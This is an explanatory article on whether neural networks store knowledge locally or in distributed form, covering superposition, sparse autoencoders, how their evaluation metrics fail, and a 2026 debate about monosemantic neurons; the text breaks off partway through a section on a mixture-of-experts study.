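# Is a neural network's knowledge localised or distributed, and what does it mean that models are grown, not made?

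## How a trained network works, and what "localised" and "distributed" mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers write the arithmetic, including which weights multiply which inputs and in what order. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's output comes close to what its designers want. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that predict text. They can have billions or even trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

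A trained language model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although no programmer typed that fact into it. Training changed only the model's weights, so the fact must be somewhere in them. The model's knowledge is localised if such a fact is stored in a few weights, which somebody could find and alter, and distributed if it is spread over millions of weights and mixed with everything else stored there. Models are said to be "grown, not made" because people set up the conditions for training but do not specify the result.

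### Neurons, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is another adjustable number, and a is the neuron's activation. The function f has to be a nonlinearity, meaning its graph is not a straight line. A common choice turns every negative total into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, stacking neurons in layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

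An example from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) shows why stacking layers helps. It uses three-letter strings made of w or l, then i or e, then g or f. Of the eight possible strings, only "wig" and "leg" are English words. Suppose a single neuron receives each letter as a separate input and fires when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold T. No choice of weights makes it fire for only those two words. To see why, let each letter stand for its weight. The neuron must fire for "wig" and "leg", so w + i + g and l + e + g must both exceed T. It must not fire for "weg" or "lig", so w + e + g and l + i + g must not exceed T. But each pair of sums adds up to w + l + i + e + 2g, which would have to be above 2T for the first pair and not above 2T for the second.

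Two extra neurons in between solve the problem. One fires when w and i occur together, the other when l and e do. A final neuron with a threshold of 1.5 gives weight 1 to each of these and to the letter g, so it fires only for "wig" and "leg". Researchers call such in-between neurons hidden units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams observed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that networks without hidden units have no internal representation and can use only the coding the outside world supplies.

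Language models use an arrangement called the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "is" can receive something from the vector at "France". The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") handles each token by itself: it passes the token's vector through a wide row of neurons and back to a vector of the original size. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

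vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Each MLP neuron has incoming weights, which determine which vectors activate it, and outgoing weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream when active.

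Training starts from random weights. The model gets a snippet of text, predicts the next token, and a separate algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually followed. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10 where the text has "Paris". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.30. The algorithm then works out, for every weight w, how the error L would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

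w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. Afterwards the probability of "Paris" might be 0.11 and the error 2.21. The model repeats the exercise trillions of times, by Quanta Magazine's account.

Each training step changes almost all the weights by a very small amount. The procedure does not assign facts to particular places, but a fact can still end up in one place if that lowers the error. The training rule alone therefore does not determine where knowledge is stored, and people have to examine trained networks to find out. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights, which stay fixed after training, and record its activations on any input, but these numbers are not labelled with what they represent.

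### Local, distributed and sparse codes

A code here pairs concepts with patterns of activity. The simplest code gives each concept its own unit, which Hinton and colleagues called a local representation. Their chapter defended distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. They drew on earlier memory models, but the distributed account people argue about today is largely theirs.

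Földiák (2002) points out in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* that a computer keyboard uses a local code, because each key stands for one character (leaving aside Shift and Control). The binary ASCII code for the same characters is a dense distributed code, in which about half the bits are on for an average character and no single bit stands for any letter. In a sparse code, which falls between the two, each concept switches on a different small share of the units.

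A local code can use several neurons for one concept. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines it as a code in which each item has its own neuron or small group of neurons, and no neuron serves two items. A hundred neurons that respond only to France would therefore still form a local code. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) describes a "sparse distributed" code, in which each cell is unlikely to respond to any particular image, but all cells are equally likely to respond across the whole range of images. A code needs both properties to be sparse in this sense, so it is not enough for most units to be silent most of the time.

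How much can each kind of code express? Take eight units, each either on or off.

| Code | Concepts it can name | Concepts that switch on any given unit | Effect of losing one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (exactly one unit on) | 8 | 1 | 1 concept disappears, 7 are untouched |
| Sparse (exactly two units on) | 28 | 7 | 7 concepts keep one of their two units, 21 are untouched |
| Dense (any pattern) | 256 | 128 | the 256 concepts merge into 128 indistinguishable pairs |

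The 28 is the number of ways to choose two units from eight (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and the 256 is 2⁸, including the pattern in which every unit is off. With a hundred units, the three figures become 100, 4,950 and roughly 10³⁰. No brain or machine will ever meet that many situations, so Földiák calls the extra power largely superfluous.

Distributed codes survive damage only if they leave some patterns unused, so the right-hand column may look odd beside the common claim that they survive it well. A code that uses every possible pattern does not survive damage at all. The two-of-eight code leaves many patterns unused, and each of its seven damaged concepts still switches on a different single unit, so somebody who knew about the damage could tell all 28 concepts apart. Duplicating units also protects a code. Földiák notes that if a unit works 99 per cent of the time, adding a duplicate that fails independently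 raises the figure to 99.99 per cent. A local code can be protected this way too, but it needs twice as many units.

Hinton and colleagues tested what happens when a small simulated network loses a unit. The network used 20 hidden units to link 20 three-letter strings to 20 arbitrary "meanings", each a random pattern over 30 output units. It could have used one hidden unit per word, but after training, each hidden unit was used for many words, and each word used many hidden units. The trained network got the meaning right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one hidden unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas in a local code it would have wiped out one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of another word. This was a tiny network trained with an old learning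 method, and a language model may not behave the same way, but the result shows that training can produce a distributed code even when a local one is possible.

Hinton and colleagues cared less about capacity and robustness than about how a network treats similar concepts. In a local code, any two concepts are equally dissimilar because their units never overlap. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees have their own unit, only that unit's connections change, so the network's predictions about gorillas stay the same. If chimpanzees and gorillas are overlapping patterns, the same learning also makes the network more likely to predict that gorillas like onions, without anyone programming it to generalise. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further small changes remove the link between liking onions and the units all apes share, but keep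 the link to the units specific to chimpanzees.

When concepts are unrelated, the same overlap causes interference, in which new learning about one disturbs old learning about another. Hinton and colleagues say that generalisation and interference are the same mechanism, and that only the task determines whether it helps or harms. Overlap also creates ambiguity when several concepts are present at once. In the two-of-eight code, if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all on, the pair of concepts could be {1,2} with {3,4}, {1,3} with {2,4}, or {1,4} with {2,3}. A keyboard-style code avoids this ambiguity, while a dense code can represent only one item at a time.

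Hinton and colleagues showed that a code can be more accurate when each unit responds to many things. In their scheme, each unit responds to any feature inside a zone of radius r, in a space with k dimensions, and the zones overlap. Moving a feature along a line changes the code each time the feature crosses the edge of a zone, so the number of crossings measures the accuracy. With n units, that number grows as n · rᵏ⁻¹. For a feature with six dimensions, such as an oriented edge in three-dimensional space, doubling the radius increases the accuracy 32-fold. With separate, non-overlapping zones, the accuracy grows only as the k-th root of n. The scheme works only if features are few and well spread out, since otherwise their zones blur together, and if neighbouring features call for similar responses.

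Hinton and colleagues accepted the evidence that different regions of the brain do different jobs, and supposed that distributed patterns occur within those regions. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". One stretch of a network could therefore handle countries without any single neuron in it standing for France, and finding this would refute neither their view nor localisation of function.

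More recently, Olah (2023) argued in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, that the word "distributed" conflates two ideas, composition and superposition. He borrowed examples of coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A code based on composition needs eight, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a red circle by switching on "red" and "circle". It uses sixteen of the 28 pairs counted above. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four bits have sixteen patterns. Olah counts this as an extreme case of superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons and is the subject of the next section.

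With the eight-neuron code, a later layer can respond to "red" and so extend what it has learned about red circles to red squares. The four-neuron code needs half as many neurons, but for most colours no weighted sum of them will pick out that colour. If Olah is right, generalising well and holding more concepts than there are units are benefits of different kinds of distributed code, and a network gets more of one by giving up some of the other. People often credit distributed codes in general with both.

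### Four questions in one word

The codes discussed so far describe a network's activity. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) described a memory model with both patterns of activation over units and modifiable connections between them, and a claim about the activations need not hold for the connections. Saying that a network's knowledge is localised can therefore be a claim about what a unit responds to, which weights carry the information, what must be intact for the behaviour, or what one can change to alter that piece of knowledge and nothing else. Knowledge can be localised in one of these senses and not in the others.

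For example, a hypothetical model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because Paris scores 20 points higher than Lyon, the next-highest word.

*Representation* means what a unit responds to. If one neuron in layer 5 is active whenever the text mentions France and at no other time, the model has a local code for France there. Recording activations over many texts is enough to establish this. But the neuron does not contain the fact about Paris, because it could be just as active in a model that answered "Lyon".

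A common way to study what a network represents is the linear probe, a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to predict some property from the activations. Olah points out that a probe for "red" would succeed on the sixteen-neuron code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though that code has no separate feature for red. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the network has a unit or a direction for it.

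A fact's *storage* is the set of weights that would have come out differently if the training texts had all said something else, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. Suppose that in the invented model, 400 neurons in layers 6 to 12 respond to the France neuron, and the outgoing weights of each add 0.05 points to the score for Paris. Together they supply the 20 points. France is then represented by a single neuron, but the fact about its capital is stored across 400 neurons in seven layers. Those same weights may also carry facts about cheese and the Tour de France. Hinton and colleagues likewise thought that an inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network. Only the connection strengths persist, and each helps to re-create many patterns.

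A part's *causal role* is how much the behaviour depends on that part being intact. Removing one of the 400 neurons lowers Paris's lead from 20 to 19.95, too little to notice, while removing the France neuron eliminates the lead. The model might also have an attention head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a block) that carries information from a country's name to the end of the sentence. Without this head, the model fails on France, Italy and Japan, so the head is necessary for the answer even though it holds no fact about France. The parts that matter most for the behaviour therefore need not be where the fact is stored, and parts that do store it can look dispensable when removed one at a time.

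Researchers therefore have to specify what kind of causal claim they are making. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) look for small sets of neurons and attention heads that pass three tests, with the capital of France as their running example. A set is necessary if switching it off drives the probability of the right answer down towards chance. It is sufficient if the model answers "Paris" when the experimenters replace "France" in the prompt with a meaningless placeholder and paste in the set's activations from an intact run. It is specific if neither intervention has much effect on other facts asked in the same way, or on the same fact asked in another way. In the four real models they examined, they found largely separate sets for the same fact when it came up in different formats, such as an open question and a multiple-choice question. If that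 holds up, we can't say what must be intact for a model to "know" the capital of France without specifying how the question is asked. They also warn that a sufficient set need not encode the whole fact, since other weights may contribute in ways their method misses.

Finally, *editability* concerns what one can change to alter this piece of knowledge and leave the rest alone. In the invented model, an engineer picks a neuron in layer 20 that had no part in the original answer. She resets its weights so that it becomes active on questions about the French capital and takes 25 points off Paris. Lyon now scores 5 points higher than Paris. Changing one neuron has overturned the answer that 400 neurons support, even though all 400 still add their 20 points. Whether this counts as a successful edit depends on whether it leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone. The altered model may well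 still answer "France" when asked which country has Paris as its capital. The neuron may also become active on questions about French history, where Paris is the right answer.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a fact in a language model by editing weights away from where existing methods had located it, and that a standard method for locating facts gave no insight into which MLP layer was best to edit. The method may still have identified parts with a real causal role. But an edit that works at some site is weak evidence that the fact was there beforehand, and knowing where a fact is may be of little help in changing it.

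## How a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons

Giving France its own neuron in the invented model was a simplification. A layer with a few thousand neurons cannot reserve one for every country, chemical, footballer and irregular verb in its training text, so it must either leave most of them out or use each neuron for several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one way a layer could share its neurons, called the superposition hypothesis.

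The hypothesis treats a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. In a layer of three neurons, "mentions France" might be the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.8). The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move along that line, and when several features are present their patterns add up:

activations = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

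Each x is the strength of a feature and each W is its direction. In the special case where a neuron stands for a single concept, that concept's direction runs along the neuron's axis, such as (0, 1, 0).

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Features represented by such directions can vary in strength without affecting one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than m features by using directions that are almost at right angles. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. This interference is tolerable because few features are present at once. Most sentences, for example, don't mention France, chess or photosynthesis.

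A space with many dimensions has room for many such directions. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, or 0.01 if there are 10,000 dimensions. If we allow overlaps up to a fixed size, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues note in their survey of the theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

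### The toy model

Would training ever produce such an arrangement by itself? Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Elhage and colleagues made up a small problem in which they chose the features. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n values into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

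h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. b is an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU, a common nonlinearity, turns negative totals into zero. Training changes W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors on some features more than errors on others.

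Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions. When every feature was present all the time, the network kept the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. When the features were rarer, it kept more of them at overlapping angles, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU kept exactly five however rare the features were. With two features and one dimension, the network switched abruptly between dropping a feature, giving it the whole dimension and making the two share. One network can therefore represent some features separately, as a local code would, and pack others together, depending on how common and how important they are.

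### Three features in two dimensions

In the smallest interesting case, three arrows of length 1 in a plane represent three features. The arrows start from the same point, at 120 degrees to each other, so any two overlap by −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Each feature is either fully present (1) or absent (0), and b is zero.

| Features present | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
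|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, the network reads it back perfectly, because the other two receive −0.5 and the ReLU sets them to 0. If two are present, the network reads each as 0.5 when it should be 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and h is the same as when none are present, so no method of reading h could tell the two cases apart.

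Suppose each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When a feature is present, at least one of the other two is also present about 2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²). The other 98 per cent of the time, the feature is recovered exactly. The obvious alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third, always guessing its average value. The table compares the two schemes by their squared error, summed over the three features and averaged over inputs.

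| How often each feature is present | Chance that a present feature meets another | Error with three shared directions | Error with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Sharing causes less error than dropping a feature whenever each feature is present less than a third of the time. When each is present 1 per cent of the time, the error is smaller by a factor of 65. Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature is present, so for rare features the error is roughly proportional to the feature's frequency, p. Sharing causes an error only when two features are present together, which happens about p² of the time, and p² shrinks much faster than p as features become rarer.

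Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets in larger toy networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions. Each feature in the triangle above gets two thirds of a dimension. Their networks also arranged features in opposite pairs (one half each), tetrahedra (three quarters) and pentagons (two fifths). They thought this geometry was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model, and said it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

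### Why rarer features pack more tightly

In a big layer, the interference on a feature depends on how many other features are present at the same time, and hardly at all on how many exist. If k others are present at full strength in a layer with m dimensions, and the overlaps are random, they partly cancel and the total interference is around √(k/m). That is 0.1 for 100 features in 10,000 dimensions, against a true signal of 1. A set of 10,000 features that are each present 1 per cent of the time has about 100 present at once. A set of 100,000 causes no more interference if each feature is present 0.1 per cent of the time, because about 100 are still present at once.

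A slightly negative bias b can remove most of the remaining interference. For example, it can push a stray reading of 0.1 below zero, which the ReLU then turns into zero. The bias also reduces the true signal, and the toy networks compensated by lengthening the directions.

Compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough idea of how tightly features could be packed. If at most k of d features are present, about k · log(d/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. With ten features present, going from 1,000 possible features to 10,000 raises that figure by only half. But recovering the features from so few dimensions requires searching for the sparsest combination that explains the activations, and a network's next layer doesn't do that search. Reading each feature with a single weighted sum takes a number of dimensions closer to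 k². For a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, Shi and colleagues give no general figure, because the answer depends on which features tend to occur together. Real features are not independent. For example, "Paris" and "France" often appear in the same sentence, so they are poor candidates for opposite directions.

Rarity also doesn't protect against deliberate interference. A tiny change to the input can slightly shift many overlapping features at once, with each shift raising the same reading. Shi and colleagues report that, as superposition formed, the toy network became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks. They also describe later experiments with small classifiers, in which all 1,000 attempted attacks failed once the network had as many dimensions as classes.

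### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. Researchers have found such polysemantic neurons, including one in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

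A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one feature, without any superposition. Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but there are still only two features in two dimensions, still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the original features. The neurons are polysemantic because the features no longer line up with them, whereas superposition depends on how many features there are and whether something can read them back.

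Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average error of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B.

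Superposition in large language models therefore "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

### Looking for the features with a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model anyone can read the directions off W. In a language model they are unknown, and researchers have to estimate them from activations. Their most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network. It takes the activations a of one layer, turns them into a long list f of feature strengths, and uses that list to rebuild the activations:

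f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

error = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The list f is usually many times longer than a. Each column of W_d is a candidate feature direction, and researchers call the full set of columns a dictionary. The first part of the error penalises bad reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises every active feature, so training favours a dictionary that can rebuild each activation from a few entries.

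The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate feature strengths. If a feature's true strength is s, the training loss is lowest when the autoencoder's estimate f equals s − λ/2, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values.

The penalty's second side effect is that it can change which features the autoencoder finds. In the three-arrow example, the first and second arrows add up to a vector of length 1 that points opposite the third. Rebuilding this vector from the three true directions takes two active entries, with a penalty of 2λ, but a dictionary with an extra entry for the pair needs only one, with a penalty of λ. If the pair occurs often enough, the penalty will favour the extra entry, even though it stands for no single feature. In a related effect called absorption, an entry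 for "European country" does not activate on France, because the entry for France has absorbed the "European country" direction and using one entry incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations recorded from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-block transformer. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. They argued that a typical feature was easier to interpret than a typical neuron, and that several features were specific, had their own effect on the output, and had no matching neuron. They chose the dictionary's size themselves. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and found no satisfactory measure of which size was right, so the method does not establish how many features a model has. They also took no position on whether the model is really made of features or features are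 just a useful description.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The best-known result was a feature that activated at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. It does not show that the model represents the bridge only in that direction, or that the millions of less famous features in the dictionary are as good.

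### What the scores are worth

Researchers cannot inspect millions of dictionary entries by hand, so they score them automatically. They give a language model passages where an entry is active and have it write a description of the entry. The model then uses that description to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activate the entry. If the predictions are accurate, the entry counts as interpretable.

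Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to networks that had learned nothing (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They took the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks. In many settings, the entries scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was smaller in larger models.

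A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any given word is rare, and a random network may well preserve information about which word it received. An autoencoder can then find an entry for "serendipitous" in a network that has never learned what the word means. But the autoencoders did pick up an effect of training that the usual score missed, which Heap and colleagues found when they checked how many distinct tokens activated each entry. Entries in random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented something more abstract.

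Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four modern designs of sparse autoencoder on the sums. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of language, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, recovered 43 per cent. It recovered 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common, so the task was not impossible in principle.

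The same researchers then limited what autoencoders on real language models could learn, either by fixing parts of them at random values or by keeping each direction within 37 degrees of a random starting point. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through its features. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features the model uses. The result doesn't make trained dictionaries worthless, though, because a limit of 37 degrees still leaves some room to learn.

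None of this counts much against superposition itself. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their artificial data, and most of the autoencoders still failed on it. Success isn't strong evidence for superposition either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the method can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Determining whether a language model packs its features this way will require other evidence.

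### A place that is not a neuron

If the superposition hypothesis is right, whether a network's knowledge is localised or distributed depends on which axes one uses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, and measured in neurons it plainly is one. But each concept would also have its own direction, which somebody could in principle find, measure and remove.

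In a layer of 10,000 neurons with features in random directions, switching off one neuron weakens the reading of an average feature by 0.01 per cent and eliminates none. Removing one feature's direction from the activations eliminates that feature and weakens the others by an average of 0.01 per cent. In the crowded three-arrow example, removing one direction would weaken each of the other features by a quarter. A concept can therefore be separated more cleanly from the rest when its direction overlaps less with theirs.

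Some concepts may not have a single direction, though. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which a concept occupies several dimensions or a quantity follows a curve. Barez and colleagues add that even if researchers find a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

A direction in the activations also has no single location in the weights. In a layer like this one, nearly every neuron's weights would help write or read the direction for France, and the same weights would serve thousands of other features. Because feature directions overlap, the calculated strength of the connection from one feature to another will rarely be exactly zero, even when the two are unrelated. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights and describes them as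 a central obstacle to getting from explaining one particular answer to describing how the model works in general.

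## Whether single neurons stand for single concepts

If networks represent features in superposition, many neurons should respond to unrelated things. For years the standard example was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, writing that it responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

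Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of neural networks, withdrew that reading in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He thinks 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

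The pool tables are the best evidence for the V shape, because nobody who thought of this as a cat-and-car neuron would have predicted them. But Cammarata found the V shape by looking again at images he already knew activated the neuron, and it is easy to find something in common after the fact. A stricter test would fix the description first and then measure the neuron's response to new images, some with V shapes and some without. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron is a pure V detector, which should respond to two plain lines as strongly as to a cat. A full account would also have to cover the cat legs.

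### A rival to superposition

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing during training and then branches out to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

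Under superposition, concepts share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, they share a neuron because they are alike, at least in the ways that matter to the network's task, so if you know one, you have a fair chance of guessing the rest.

The two explanations also differ about what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the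 large ones had a neuron for each kind. Superposition would suggest instead that neurons in the small versions would each respond to unrelated things.

Elhage and colleagues' toy network couldn't have done this. Its features were independent random numbers, so no two of them had anything in common, as real cars do, and the network could only drop features or overlap them. The two results can therefore both be right, and networks may still use superposition when their features really are unrelated.

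Cammarata also takes back a second piece of evidence from 2020, a circuit (a group of connected neurons) in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network was not superposition, though there may be others, since few people have looked for them neuron by neuron.

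### Counting neurons with one job

Cammarata has done a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in many recent language models compute two weighted sums of the token's vector, called the gate and the up value, and multiply them:

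activation = SiLU(gate) × up

addition to the residual stream = activation × w

SiLU is a nonlinearity that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The up value can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector w to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. The same neuron can therefore serve one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, which the audit counts as two clean poles.

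Although 90 per cent of poles are clean, the share of neurons with two clean poles may be lower. It would be 81 per cent (0.9²) if a neuron's two poles were independent, and some of those neurons would still have a different function at each pole.

People have often compared the 90 per cent with a figure from 2023, when a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model, and counts whole neurons by a different standard. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL, which allows a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that he now reckons about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage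 points either way.

GPT-2 XL didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Whether Cammarata has discovered something about networks or redefined "interpretable" depends on which contributed more.

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years about the dangers of AI, replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, though thezvi read him as slightly less pessimistic than before. Neither reply includes a measurement, so neither settles how large the problem is.

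Cammarata himself says the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. With a low threshold, each neuron seems to stand for more concepts. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less specific than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. When Cammarata studied small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he estimated that closer to 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

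The audit most needs a control. Heap and colleagues' random networks, described in the previous section, scored well for interpretability without having learned anything. If the same graders also labelled random mixtures of neurons, without knowing which were mixtures, the gap between the two scores would show how much of the 90 per cent is due to the network rather than the graders' ingenuity.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

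*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study by Cammarata's colleagues, followed the essay on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's layers contain many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's average error rose by 2.9 per cent. If the error started at 2, for example, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

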